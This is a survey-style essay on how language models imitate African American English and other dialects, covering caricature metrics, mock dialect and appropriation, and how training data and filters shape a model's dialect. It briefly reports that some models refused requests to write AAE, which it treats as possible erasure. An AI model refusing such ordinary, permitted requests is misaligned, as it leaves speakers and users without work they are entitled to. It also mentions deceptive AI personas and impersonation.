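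Something like model B exists. In the tweets Dunlap and McCoy studied, speakers, Llama 3 and GPT-4o-mini all dropped the copula in about 255 of every 10,000 sentences. But the program found no case where either model dropped it after "he" or "she", two of the subjects after which speakers drop it most often. The program probably misread some sentences, because its list of the speakers' most common subjects includes "me". As expected from the rule, "I" is not on that list.

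Matching both the rate and the places still wouldn't make a text authentic. A program that counts copulas will miss "wuz", the tough neighbourhood, and any other feature that isn't on its list.

### Measuring caricature

In everyday use, a caricature exaggerates its subject but keeps it recognisable. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) turns this idea into a measure for text that a model writes in the voice of a group. Individuation is whether the text differs from what the model writes for an unspecified "person". Exaggeration is whether the text is about the group when it should be about the topic. A text must meet both conditions to count as a caricature, so a complete distortion that nobody could connect with the group doesn't count.

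In one study, researchers had GPT-4 write forum comments on a range of topics for 15 personas, including a neutral "person", with 100 comments for each combination of persona and topic. To test individuation, they trained a classifier to distinguish a persona's comments from those of the neutral "person". If the classifier did no better than guessing, there was no caricature and no need for further tests.

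To test exaggeration, they needed two reference points: comments on the topic by a "person", and comments by the persona with no topic given. They picked out the words that most distinguished these two sets and used them to define an axis, $V$, running from the topic towards the persona. They then measured how far the comments of interest lay along it:

$$\text{exaggeration} = \frac{\cos(S_{p,t}, V) - \cos(S_t, V)}{\cos(S_p, V) - \cos(S_t, V)}$$

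Here $S_{p,t}$ is the persona's comments on the topic, $S_t$ is the neutral person's comments on it, and $S_p$ is the persona's comments with no topic. The cosine, $\cos$, is higher when a text points more in the direction of the persona. If the cosine were 0.1 for $S_t$, 0.5 for $S_p$ and 0.4 for $S_{p,t}$, the score would be 0.3 divided by 0.4, or 0.75. A score of 0 means that the persona discusses the topic much as anyone would, and a score of 1 means that the comments point toward the persona as much as they would with no topic. When GPT-4 wrote as a nonbinary person about computers and electronics, for example, the comments were mostly about being nonbinary.

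In the forum setting, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas scored highest for caricature, and broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones. The woman persona scored low, even though its comments included a delighted review of a vacuum cleaner. Cheng and colleagues use this example to show that text can contain a stereotype without being a caricature in their sense.

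The measure has a more serious limit when applied to dialect. Every text in the formula comes from the model, so the score shows only how closely a comment resembles the model's own portrayal of a group. If a model's portrayal of Black Americans happened to be accurate, its comments could still score 1. The measure can therefore support a claim that the model exaggerates, but only text from real speakers can show that an imitation of their dialect is inaccurate.

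Later work has mostly used CoMPosT to study simulated people. *Shachi* (2025), a toolkit for such simulations, repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 to check that its software could reproduce published results. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) put caricatured personas into simulated social networks and examined which parts of a persona's political description produce extreme partisans. *Back in Style* (2026) is more relevant to dialect because it checks one feature of style at a time. The rank correlation between GPT-5 mini's use of filler words and the intended level was 0.03 when the instructions named only a type of person, but 0.65 when they defined the feature. A request for "AAE" is much like naming a type of person, because it also leaves the model to fill in the details.

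### Speaking as a group, or as outsiders imagine it

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, argue that the details a model fills in often come from outsiders. Text on the internet rarely states who wrote it, and a sighted person may well have written a text that contains the words "a blind person". A model imitating a blind person may therefore draw on what others have written about blind people. Answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it couldn't see "the images of crowds at the border", which is what a sighted person might expect to matter.

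To test this, Wang and colleagues collected answers from people in various groups to questions such as what it is like to be a woman in American society today. They also asked people outside each group to answer as if they belonged to it. Then they checked which set the models' answers resembled more. Four models and six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons for each group on this question. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people.

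Black people were not among the groups for which most comparisons came out this way. The study therefore doesn't show that a model's AAE is a white person's idea of AAE, and it wasn't designed to test this, since it compared what people said and not their grammar. It does show that a model can portray a group as outsiders imagine it. Researchers could adapt its method to dialect by collecting both outsiders' attempts at AAE and speakers' own writing, then checking which the model's version is closer to.

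The paper also found that using a typically Black name in the prompt, such as Darnell Pierre, often brought the answers closer to those of real Black participants than the label "Black man" did, perhaps because people sign their writing with names, not labels. Labels could also lead a model to use dialect that nobody had requested. Answering as a Black woman, Llama 2 began most of its replies with "Oh, girl" and also wrote "I'm like, YAASSSSS".

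The models' answers also varied less than people's for nearly every group and measure. Across 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. Adding detail to a persona may not help, since *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya and Singla, 2026) found that richer descriptions made simulated people more alike. Wang and colleagues tested models from 2023 and expected newer ones trained in the same way to have the same faults. But Sun and colleagues found a large gap between GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in a different kind of flattening, which suggests that models can differ a good deal.

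### Is there an authentic version to get wrong?

All of this assumes that we know what the real dialect is, even though speakers vary. To find the most natural AAE they could and limit code-switching, De Timmerman and colleagues used only interviews in which the interviewer was African American and close to the speaker. Even so, 37 of the 100 stretches of conversation contained none of the five AAE features they looked for, though the people in them were still AAE speakers.

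The sociolinguist Mary Bucholtz has criticised her own field for treating some speakers as more authentic than others, typically those whose speech seems least influenced by the outside world. She prefers to study how people come to count as authentic, and who decides. On this view, a researcher who picks the "best" AAE for comparison is helping to decide whose speech counts as authentic. The AAE of a lawyer who switches to standard English at work is no less authentic than that of someone who never switches.

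"Native speaker" has the same problem, and researchers handle it in different ways. Sandoval and colleagues recruited Black Americans who said they were familiar with AAE. *DialectGen* (2025) gave people a quiz on whether ten sentences were acceptable in their own variety and used their answers to match them to a dialect. Relying on people's own accounts lets in some who know the dialect only slightly. The quiz avoids that, but it could exclude a real speaker whose AAE lacks the features it tests. Speakers can also disagree with the transcripts. Sandoval and colleagues' raters saw more AAE features in some models' text than in what real AAE speakers had said.

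A word can have several correct forms in a dialect, but other forms can still be wrong. English speakers pronounce "bath" in different ways, but "booth" is wrong everywhere. Magdy and colleagues accepted any spelling that native speakers recognised from texting or social media, and their annotators still found thousands of errors. Speakers can also agree on what is natural without formal rules. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, three AAE speakers from different parts of the United States judged whether texts were natural AAE. All three gave the same answer for 87.0% of real tweets and for 79.6% of the versions a model produced by translating the tweets into standard English and back into AAE.

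This reply works best for errors that show up in a single sentence, such as "I tall", "totame" or Egyptian Arabic with a Palestinian verb. It is weaker for errors of proportion. A real person may drop nearly every copula or have grown up in a tough neighbourhood, so no single text with either feature is clearly wrong. The error appears only across many requests, when a model includes these features far more often than they occur among real speakers, so someone who sees only their own conversation with a chatbot cannot notice it.

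## Mockery and appropriation when outsiders use a dialect

Some linguists argue that expressions like "no problemo", which an American might say without trying to speak Spanish (the Spanish is "no hay problema"), demean Spanish speakers. They use the term "mock dialect" for outsiders' use of simplified or distorted features of a dialect, often as a joke, in a way that conveys a low view of its speakers. Nearly all of this research is about people talking and writing, so it applies to language models only if its explanation of the harm doesn't depend on there being a human speaker.

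### A joke that needs a stereotype

An influential explanation comes from an anthropologist at the University of Arizona. Hill (1998), in *Language, Race, and White Public Space*, analysed Mock Spanish, the scraps of Spanish that white Americans drop into English to be funny. For several years she noted what she overheard and collected coffee cups, greeting cards, souvenir placemats and advertising fliers. She found four main techniques:

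- Giving an ordinary Spanish word a negative or comic meaning. "Adios" is a normal goodbye in Spanish, but in Mock Spanish it can mean "get lost".
- Borrowing crude Spanish words to avoid English ones, as on a coffee cup that reads "Caca de Toro".
- Adding Spanish-looking pieces to English words, as in "el cheap-o" and "mucho trouble-o".
- Mangling the pronunciation or spelling on purpose, as in "Grassy-ass" for "gracias".

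One of Hill's examples is the humorous use of "mañana" to mean "later". Suppose someone tells a colleague, with a grin, that a late report will be ready "mañana". The word itself just means "tomorrow", so to get the joke, the colleague has to think of Spanish speakers as lazy people who put things off. Both of them rely on that idea without stating it. The speaker seems relaxed and good-humoured, and can truthfully deny having said anything about Mexicans.

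A joke like "no problemo" conveys two messages. Direct indexicality is the message about the person telling the joke, who seems funny or well travelled and is happy to seem so. Indirect indexicality is the message about Spanish speakers, which the teller doesn't acknowledge. People often begin an openly prejudiced remark with "I'm not a racist, but". Hill points out that this opening makes no sense before "no problemo", because no claim follows that would need an excuse.

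The colleague has to know the stereotype to get the joke, but doesn't have to believe it. Since the joke seems to work only on people who already know the stereotype, it is less obvious how it spreads it. Each use may confirm that the stereotype is common knowledge, so colleagues can assume that they all know it. People who don't know it yet, such as children, may also work it out from what makes the adults laugh.

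A careless imitation can also reflect a difference in power even when nobody is joking, because one group can get the other's language wrong without consequence. Hill drew on another researcher's study of Puerto Ricans in New York, some of whom, though fluent in both languages, worried so much about their English in front of officials and teachers that they could not speak at all. White people's mistakes in Spanish attract no such attention. Restrooms across the American Southwest had signs reading "Lava sus manos" ("Wash your hands"), a three-word phrase with three grammatical errors by one scholar's count.

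Some of Hill's evidence directly supports the link to stereotypes. Greeting cards in Mock Spanish often came with crude drawings of "Mexicans". A Chicano school counsellor in Tucson told her that most teachers there never used Spanish "unless it's something negative", and Chicano and Latino people at her lectures strongly agreed with her analysis. But she picked the examples herself and didn't test what listeners have in mind when they laugh. Her claim that nobody can understand Mock Spanish without the stereotype also seems too strong. "Fleas Navidad", which appears every year on Christmas cards beside a scratching dog, works as a pun for someone who has never thought about Mexicans. The claim is more convincing for "mañana", or for a cartoon of the politician Ross Perot running for "El Presidente", which is funny only to someone who can picture a dictator covered in undeserved medals.

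### From parody websites to Hollywood

In December 1996 the school board of Oakland, California, passed a resolution on improving the English of its African American students. The resolution set off a national argument about Ebonics, as many people then called AAE, and parodies soon appeared online. In *Mock Ebonics*, Ronkin and Karn (1999) examined 23 of these web pages and analysed nine closely, about 226,000 words in all. Using Hill's approach, they found that the parodists used spelling, grammar, word meanings and ways of conversing to make AAE look defective. The pages also blamed Black students and their communities, rather than a racist society, for poor results at school. The parodies were open about their target, so readers could hardly miss the low opinion behind them.

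Mockery can also come with admiration. *Voicing the Other* (Smokoski, 2016), a master's thesis, examines a crowd-sourced collection of social media posts in which people who don't speak AAE used bits of it. The posters borrowed the toughness and coolness they associated with Black culture while repeating negative stereotypes of the people who talk that way. Because the posts were collected as examples of mock AAE, they can't be used to estimate how much of outsiders' AAE online is mocking.

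The closest match to language models' errors comes from film. Bucholtz and Lopez (2011), in *Performing blackness, forming whiteness*, studied 59 films from 1976 to 2008 in which a white middle-class character uses features of AAE. They call these performances linguistic minstrelsy, after the blackface minstrel shows of the nineteenth century, in which white performers darkened their faces with burnt cork and played comic Black characters. The actors in the films imitate Black people largely through language, along with clothes and gestures, and rarely wear such make-up.

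In *Bringing Down the House* (2003), Steve Martin plays a stiff lawyer who puts on a young man's hip hop clothes to get into a Black nightclub, where he tries out old slang in a falsetto. Bucholtz and Lopez describe three steps in how such a scene works. First, it shows the audience that this voice is not the character's own. Second, it makes his imitation of the dialect so inaccurate that viewers recognise a parody. Third, it reduces the many things that AAE can convey to a few stock types, such as the tough Black criminal whom the white character tries to copy. Those types then become the easiest material for later films to use.

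Martin is mainly making fun of the lawyer, a white man who can't talk like a Black man, which complicates the charge of mockery. But to enjoy the lawyer's failure, the audience has to accept the film's idea of how a Black man talks, and that idea is simplistic. Actors in the 59 films relied heavily on "yo" and on slang about sex and violence. They often used "be", which AAE speakers use for habits, but sometimes they used it simply to mean "is". They never used terms that few outsiders know. A model makes similar mistakes when it adds "ain't" indiscriminately and gets the copula wrong.

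But the features alone don't make a performance minstrelsy. Bucholtz and Lopez left out films in which a white character belongs to a Black community and talks like everyone else in it. They left out *8 Mile* because its star, the rapper Eminem, also draws on AAE off screen. An accurate recording can also become mockery. NC State's *How Memes Use Humor to Discredit African-American English* describes linguistics student Shalina Omar's small exploratory study of video memes, some of which set people's television interviews to music. The speakers were using their own AAE, but the memes could still reinforce negative views of Black culture.

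### Mockery without a mocker

A language model has no opinion of Black people or Singaporeans, so perhaps it can't mock them. *Should We Be Offended by AI Slurs?* (Aytekin, 2025) argues that an insult requires a conscious speaker who understands the words and means to hurt. A model that predicts likely words meets none of these conditions, so it can produce insulting text without insulting anyone. *Authorship and ChatGPT* (Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker, 2024) concludes more broadly that ChatGPT cannot perform any speech acts, such as asserting or promising. If that is right, it presumably can't mock anyone either.

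In Hill's account, the harm of mock dialect doesn't depend on the speaker's intentions. The white Americans she studied almost always denied that their Mock Spanish could be racist, and her argument doesn't require that they were lying. A colleague who laughs at "mañana" draws on a stereotype of Spanish speakers whatever the speaker meant. Corvi and colleagues give a reason to extend this account to language models. They base the meaning of a model's output on how a human reader takes it. Models imitate human communication, and people interpret the result by the same conventions that they use with one another.

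A chatbot's lack of intent can even count against it. Callahan (2014), in *The importance of being earnest*, notes that people in earlier studies of Mock Spanish said that a speaker's intentions, or a relationship with the listener, could make it less offensive. Mass media can rely on these much less, which is one reason Callahan studied them. A chatbot is in a similar position because it has neither good intentions nor an established friendship with the user.

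The bigger difficulty is that most imitations by language models aren't jokes. In Hill's explanation, listeners call up the stereotype because they need it to understand the humour. When a user asks for a complaint about a late parcel in AAE, the reader can understand the complaint without thinking of any stereotype. The text may still mislead readers about AAE or offend people who speak it, but those harms need another explanation. For instance, when a model gives a speaker a childhood in a tough neighbourhood, the stereotype is in the text itself, so the reader doesn't have to infer it.

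The theory of mock dialect applies best to imitations that read as comic, either because the user asked for a funny version or because the model used so many dialect features that the result looks like a parody. When the user asked for comedy, there is a human intention behind the imitation, but otherwise there is only the reader's impression, and readers may differ. A cheerful imitation can still be mockery. Mock Spanish is usually good-humoured, the stereotyped text that Dunlap and McCoy collected from models was more cheerful than real speakers' text, and Corvi and colleagues count flattering stereotypes as stereotypes.

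People may have good reason to take offence at a model's output even if the model can't mock them. Aytekin argues that they can object to the prejudice in the training text, and to the people who chose to build and release a system containing it, without believing that the model is malicious. It doesn't follow that every offensive imitation reflects a bad choice by a developer.

### When the imitation is good

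Making models more accurate would probably help with mockery. But other complaints are about appropriation, in which outsiders use a dialect for their own benefit without its speakers' consent, credit or control. Greater accuracy alone wouldn't prevent this, because even an imitation with no mistakes can be appropriation.

Outsiders want to use low-ranking dialects because those dialects can carry covert prestige, a social value alongside the official stigma. AAE can make a person sound cool in a setting where nobody is judging their grammar. This benefit often goes to people who don't bear the stigma. The State News (2022), the student newspaper at Michigan State University, quoted a Black student who tried to "turn it off" in interviews to avoid seeming unprofessional or unintelligent. The same article described AAE as increasingly trendy among people who aren't Black. BuzzFeed News argued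 that the rapper Bhad Bhabie and the actor Awkwafina had profited from a Black-sounding way of speaking without having to live with the effects of segregation.

Advertisers have the same incentive. Zebrowski's analysis of mock dialect in Volkswagen and Subway commercials argues that companies borrow minority ways of speaking because it helps sell things, not only because it keeps a social order in place. A soft-drinks company, for example, might want social media posts in AAE. If its language model wrote AAE badly, the posts would embarrass the company and give it a reason to hire writers who speak the dialect. With a model that wrote AAE well, it could publish the posts without paying anyone in the community. Smith and colleagues describe this as value moving upward, from the people who made the language to the companies that sell it.

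Developers sometimes appropriate a language by training a model on it without permission, however well the model later speaks it. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) defines *appropriation* in speech technology as taking a marginalised group's voice without permission for the benefit or entertainment of dominant groups. The survey cites speech models that developers trained on recordings of Indigenous languages and released without consulting the speakers or their communities.

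A related complaint is that a dialect's speakers lose credit for expressions that outsiders borrow. An American who says "nada" for "nothing" still sounds like they are using Spanish. But "what's happening?" came from AAE, as Hill points out, and most white readers now hear it only as casual English, though many Black Americans recognize its origin. Hill quotes a member of Oprah Winfrey's studio audience who complained that commercials used Black dialect every day while people told its speakers that they didn't talk properly.

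A popular ChatGPT add-on called "Gen Z Translator" does something similar with newer words. It offers to fill any short text with the slang of people born from the late 1990s on, and Smith and colleagues report that it frequently produces AAE, though they don't count how often. A writer at TheHub.news finds this kind of relabelling absurd, because her grandmothers spoke that way and died before most of Generation Z could talk. Greater accuracy makes the problem worse, because users would learn little from clumsy slang, but they learn a false history of the words when the tool writes fluent AAE and labels it "Gen Z".

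Impersonation is the most serious of these worries. A fluent model lets outsiders pass as members of a community whose dialect they could not write themselves. Smith and colleagues point to Russian misinformation accounts that posed as Black people online. Such operations were under way in 2016, years before chatbots could write convincing AAE, so this kind of deception doesn't require models. But models could make it easier and remove the mistakes that might reveal an outsider to members of the community. They could also help someone enter a community's online spaces and watch it.

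Companies have also openly presented software as a member of a group. Meta ran an Instagram profile for Liv, an AI persona described as a Black queer mother of two. In January 2025 the Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah shared a conversation in which she asked the chatbot about its creators and received an answer describing a team with no Black members. Meta removed the profile that month, amid wider criticism of its AI accounts. The answer is poor evidence about Meta's staff, because chatbots seldom have reliable information about who built them. The objection to Liv is that Meta gave it a biography claiming a family and the experience of being Black, when it had neither. That objection doesn't depend on the chatbot's answer or on the quality of its AAE.

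People sometimes call such imitations digital blackface, a term that Smith and colleagues apply to imitating people of colour with tools that generate speech, music and images. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (2026) cites a report on racist AI-generated videos that drew millions of views on TikTok. Such videos may be more harmful when they are realistic, because viewers who can't tell that a person is invented have less reason to discount what that person says.

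### Haven't dialects always spread?

One objection to the charge of appropriation is that words have always spread between groups. Nobody has to stop using a word because someone else has started, so borrowing isn't much like theft. Borrowing can also be friendly. Hill describes research on British teenagers in which white working-class girls learned the Panjabi words of songs and Bengali children spoke Jamaican Creole. She treats this as a possible exception to her argument, although she notes an earlier study in which such habits faded by about the age of 16.

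Ilbury and Walcott's *Gen Z language?* examines 300 TikTok videos about AAE and "Gen Z language". The users who described the spread of AAE as natural diffusion were mainly white. Black creators worried that the public would stop associating AAE with the people who speak it every day. Ilbury and Walcott share that worry, and think that relabelling AAE as "Gen Z language" threatens its vitality and its recognition as a Black variety of English.

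Even if the words spread naturally, that doesn't answer the complaint that dialect speakers are penalized for using them while outsiders are not. The student who hides his dialect in interviews gains nothing from its popularity on TikTok. But employers impose that penalty, and he would face the same interviewers if teenagers stopped saying "slay". The complaint about unequal treatment is therefore fair, but it gives less reason to tell outsiders not to borrow the words.

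The complaint about credit is harder to dismiss when a language model is involved, because somebody chose the name "Gen Z Translator" and could have mentioned AAE in its description, whereas nobody controls how slang passes between teenagers. Even so, describing the history accurately would take some care. Most of the videos were about words and phrases, not grammar, and Ilbury and Walcott trace expressions such as "slay" to both AAE and the queer community.

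### Which of these harms have researchers found in models?

Smith and colleagues include appropriation in a taxonomy of five problems. They argue that all five come from standard language ideology, the belief that some varieties of a language are better than others. They built the taxonomy from existing research and ran no new tests. The taxonomy separates what researchers have documented from what Smith and colleagues expect to follow. The table below keeps that division, with changes where a "documented" item concerns people rather than language models.

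| Problem | Documented in language technology | Projected, or documented only in people |
|---|---|---|
| The standard as default | Models reply mostly in Standard American English, even to other varieties | Users come to think of the standard as more correct |
| Worse service | Models understand some varieties less well, and hate-speech filters wrongly flag AAE | Speakers change how they write to get better answers, at a psychological cost |
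| Stereotyped production | Native speakers judged output for minoritized varieties to be more demeaning | Public opinion of the speakers gets worse |
| Appropriation | A "Gen Z" tool frequently produces AAE without crediting it | Companies profit at speakers' expense, and impersonators use models to pass as members |
| Suppression and erasure | Filters flag dialect text more often than standard text | Dialects lose ground as people rely more on AI |

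*The five problems in the taxonomy of Smith and colleagues, sorted by type of evidence.*

The evidence is firmest for the models' default behavior. When Fleisig and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 without asking for imitation, features of the user's variety fell by more than 84% in its replies for all eight varieties, and by more than 96% for AAE and for Singaporean, Jamaican and Scottish English. The evidence that models produce stereotyped dialect also comes from tests of real models. In both cases, claims about how the output affects readers' beliefs are projections.

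The entry for appropriation has much weaker support than its place in the taxonomy suggests. The sources that Smith and colleagues list as documenting it in AI include the film study by Bucholtz and Lopez and a paper on the rapper Iggy Azalea, neither of which is about AI. Their source for the relabelling of AAE as youth slang is a 2022 Washington Post report on how people misidentify the dialect. In the text, they mostly write that models "may" or "could" contribute to such harms. This is a reasonable way to warn about a new technology, but a reader who sees only the column headings could take the harms for established facts.

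The source cited for suppression, in which models refuse to respond, also doesn't directly support the claim, because it studies racial bias in datasets for detecting hate speech. A filter wrongly flagging a tweet is different from a chatbot declining to write one. Sandoval and colleagues provide better evidence, as some of the models they prompted for AAE refused to write it. A developer could use refusals to prevent appropriation, though Smith and colleagues count that as a possible form of erasure too.

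The gap in the evidence on appropriation will matter more as models improve. If their AAE becomes good enough that speakers no longer hear a parody, speakers should rate it as less demeaning. But those ratings would not show whether a company had used the text to avoid paying a writer, or a stranger had used it to join a group chat.

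## How training text distorts a dialect

A model's African American English (AAE) can resemble an outsider's because outsiders wrote some of the text it learned from. In training, a company's attempt at slang in an advertisement counts as much as a message between two friends. What the model learns about AAE depends on who writes something like AAE online, which pages developers collect, which of those they keep after filtering, and how they train the model afterwards. Researchers have studied these steps one at a time, without tracing a bad sentence in a model's output back to the text that caused it.

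### How much AAE a training collection contains

*Data Caricatures* examined 12 openly available collections of text for training language models. One of them, a cleaned-up copy of part of the web called C4, has 365 million documents. That is too many to read, so the researchers used a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. It was trained on tweets to link words with demographic groups, and the researchers counted a document as AAE when the classifier gave AAE as the most likely label.

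| Collection | Documents | Counted as AAE |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 0.007% |
| C4 | 365 million | 0.07% |
| C4 before removal of pages with banned words | 395 million | 0.11% |
| RedPajama-v2 (estimate from a sample) | 20.8 billion | 0.18% |

*Share of documents that the classifier labelled as AAE in some of the collections, from Data Caricatures.*

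The paper's headline figure of 0.007% comes from RedPajama, where about one document in 15,000 counted as AAE. The share is even lower in FineWeb-Edu, which the researchers included as a baseline, but its makers kept only pages with high educational value. The researchers conclude that AAE is underrepresented compared with the US population. That comparison is a little unfair, because many AAE speakers write standard English in public. Even a perfect copy of the web would therefore contain less AAE than a population count suggests, but these shares are still tiny.

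A model can attempt the dialect even when its training data contains very little of it. OLMo-2-7B was trained on two of the collections, in which the classifier labelled about 0.02% and 0.03% of documents as AAE. Kou and colleagues found that, when asked to write in AAE, the model still used AAE features more than half as often as real speakers do. A small amount of AAE text can evidently have a large effect on a model's output, so it matters what kind of AAE that text contains.

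### Who wrote the AAE in it

Three native speakers of AAE, all with some training in linguistics or computational linguistics, read 1,054 of the C4 texts that the classifier had picked out. They first judged whether a human had written each text and whether it contained any AAE features. The higher the classifier's confidence, the less often they found AAE.

| Classifier's probability of AAE | Documents in C4 | Judged to contain AAE features |
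|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 or more | 120 | 23.0% |

*Annotators' judgments at each level of the classifier's confidence, from Data Caricatures.*

Many of the false alarms were lists of search terms and the names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The classifier had learned to associate such words with AAE, so a page made up mostly of them presumably scores higher than a real conversation, where they are mixed with ordinary ones. Other false alarms were in a different variety. For example, the annotators pointed out a passage in Hawaiian Creole that contained the phrase "we no mo husban".

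This makes the shares in the first table rough. When the bands are weighted by size, only about 42% of the documents scoring above 0.5 contained AAE features. The five bands add up to about 60,000 documents, but the count for C4 was 280,604, so most of the counted documents scored below 0.5, a range the annotators did not read. The classifier must also have missed some AAE, such as a few lines of dialogue in a long standard English page. The true shares could be higher or lower, but AAE is rare unless the error is enormous.

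The annotators then judged who had written the texts that did contain AAE features. They thought 51% of those in C4 were unlikely to come from a native speaker. About 70% of this group didn't look human-written, although C4's pages date from before ChatGPT. The rest, roughly 15% of the C4 texts with AAE features, looked like the work of human outsiders. Some were companies' social media posts, including one with the line "Ball out by clicking the link below". Others were forum posts, such as "Dat be that real deal Hip Hop!", in which "be" seems to mean "is", as it sometimes did for the actors in Bucholtz and Lopez's films. According to the researchers, such texts often exaggerate AAE features.

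Annotators can't be sure who wrote a web page. In an earlier study, people judged 21% of genuine AAE texts to be unnatural or not human-written, so some of the 51% are probably genuine too. Even after a generous allowance for such mistakes, a substantial part of the apparent AAE in C4 seems to come from people or machines that don't speak it. This is the most direct evidence that a model's AAE comes partly from non-speakers.

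*Data Caricatures* goes further and says that low-quality AAE text, such as text by non-native writers, poses representational harms to AAE speakers. It defines quality as how faithfully a text portrays how native speakers talk and, through that, their culture. The study measured texts and didn't test for harm. Hardly anyone will ever read C4 itself, so any harm from training on it would have to come through what models then write.

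Native speakers' writing can also give a false impression of the dialect if it comes mostly from one setting. About 12% of the AAE documents in C4 shared a run of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) with hip hop lyrics. The researchers regard this as a minimum, because they would miss a lyric with "goin" in place of "going". But eight tokens is short enough for an everyday phrase to match by accident. The researchers could classify few of the documents by the subject of their website, but most of those came from entertainment sites. A model that learned AAE from such pages would have seen a lot of language from performers and little from people handling everyday tasks.

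The annotators also judged 28.9% of the AAE texts in C4 inappropriate for a language model to generate, and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. A text could be judged inappropriate without being judged to reinforce stereotypes, as with "He gon fuk around & drown off this?", which got the lowest possible score for both appropriateness and stereotyping. Many of the inappropriate texts contained swear words with altered spellings, so the 28.9% partly measures swearing, which real speakers do too. The 24.5% is a closer measure of misrepresentation, but the annotators hardly agreed on which texts reinforced stereotypes.

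### What the filters remove

Developers filter the text they collect before training on it. C4's makers discarded pages that contained any word on a block list. This removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that the classifier had labelled as AAE. It also changed which AAE features were common. The zero copula, as in "she tall", was the most frequent feature before filtering but much less prominent afterwards. The block list also did some good by reducing the share of the AAE texts that were inappropriate or stereotyped.

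In the tweets that Dunlap and McCoy studied, Llama 3 and GPT-4o-mini dropped the copula about as often as speakers did, although a model trained on such text might be expected to drop it too rarely. The developers of those models haven't published their training text, so nobody outside can check how common the feature was in it. However common it was, we can't infer a model's errors from the proportions in a public collection alone.

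Filters could also change the balance between speakers and outsiders. In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 AAE posts, speakers wrote 800 and companies wrote 200. Half of the speakers' posts contain a banned word, but only a tenth of the companies' posts do, because companies are careful about swearing. The block list leaves 400 posts by speakers and 180 by companies, so the companies' share rises from 20% to 31%. *Data Caricatures* didn't measure removal rates separately for speakers' and outsiders' texts, so we don't know whether this happens.

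Newer filters use a model to rate quality. Developers commonly choose reference text they consider good, such as Wikipedia, train a small classifier to tell it from ordinary web pages, and keep the pages that most resemble the reference text. The researchers tested 16 filters, including ones for language and toxicity, on documents from RedPajama-v2, and 13 were more likely to keep standard English than AAE. Two of the other three used Wikipedia as their reference, even though it is written almost entirely in standard English.

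The paper doesn't discuss a problem with this result. It counted a document as AAE if the classifier gave it a probability of at least 0.8, but in C4 fewer than a third of such documents contained any AAE features. The same may not be true of RedPajama-v2, but if it is, some of the filters may have been rejecting lists of rappers' names, as a quality filter should.

A second test avoided this problem by using texts from known sources: transcripts of conversations with AAE speakers, AAE tweets and hip hop lyrics. Of the 16 filters, 11 were more likely to keep the conversations than the tweets or lyrics, and 12 were more likely to keep the tweets than the lyrics. So filters tend to be more likely to keep natural speech than performance. But transcripts of everyday conversation are scarce online, and the researchers suspect that the sources of the text matter more than the filters.

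### Scots and Nigerian Pidgin

The less genuine text a language variety has online, the more one careless writer can affect it. In August 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written tens of thousands of articles for the Scots edition of Wikipedia. (Whether Scots is a language or a dialect of English is disputed.) *How a Scots Wikipedia scandal highlighted AI's data problem* (Rivero, 2020) describes the articles as English "with a put-on Scottish accent". They ignored Scots grammar and vocabulary. The teenager had spent years on them and apparently believed the Scots was real.

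Outsiders can't easily detect such a mistake. By 2014 one Wikipedia editor had proposed closing the whole Scots edition in the mistaken belief that it was a practical joke. Someone who doesn't know Scots may be unable to tell it from a parody, so a developer who downloads a few hundred language editions at once can't be expected to notice fake Scots among them.

Many language models train on Wikipedia, and little other Scots text was available. The computer scientist Jeanna Matthews told Rivero that developers add a further risk by also testing their models on Wikipedia. A model that had learned the teenager's Scots could then score well because the test answers contained the same mistakes. Volunteers have since deleted many of the articles, but copies that developers downloaded earlier still contain them. It is plausible that the articles damaged some models' Scots, but Rivero's story reports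 only that they could have and includes no test of any model.

In *Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?*, Adelani, Doğruöz and colleagues (2024) tested language models on Nigerian Pidgin and compared two written forms of it. The BBC has published news in one form since 2017, for readers across West Africa. Nigerian volunteers have written Wikipedia articles in the other, Naija, since 2022, and try to write it the way Nigerians speak. "Two persons in the car were injured" is "Two pesin in di car dey injured" in the BBC's form and "Na wund di two pesin get for di moto" in Naija.

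Adelani and colleagues took 500 Naija sentences from Wikipedia, had one person translate them into English, and had another translate the English into the BBC's style of Pidgin. They asked models to translate the English into Pidgin and scored the results by how many short runs of letters and words they shared with the human versions. They also scored the English sentences against the Pidgin in the same way, to see how much the languages differed.

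| Text scored | Against the BBC's style | Against Naija |
|---|---|---|
| The English, untranslated | 73.4 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 74.8 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o, one example | 79.7 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o, five examples | 83.1 | 54.7 |

*Similarity to human-written Pidgin, with 100 as a perfect match, from Adelani and colleagues.*

GPT-4o's translations came much closer to the BBC's Pidgin than to Naija, but the untranslated English shows nearly the same gap because the BBC's style is closer to English. Without examples, GPT-4o did barely better than leaving the sentences in English. The gap is therefore weaker evidence of a bias towards the BBC's form than Adelani and colleagues take it to be. The effect of examples is more convincing, since five of them raised the score for the BBC's style by 8.3 points and the score for Naija by only 3.0. We'd expect this if GPT-4o had already learned the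 BBC's style in training and the examples prompted it to use that style.

Adelani and colleagues conclude that current models work only from the BBC's form, "probably" because more of it is available online. By one count, there were 160,000 sentences in the BBC's form and 25,000 in Naija. The conclusion is a bit strong for an experiment on translation alone, and the explanation is inferred from the amounts of text. Part of the difference between the two forms is only spelling. The BBC's style has "different areas" where the Wikipedia version has "difren aria", and since Naija has no official spelling, a model that uses either one hasn't made a spelling mistake.

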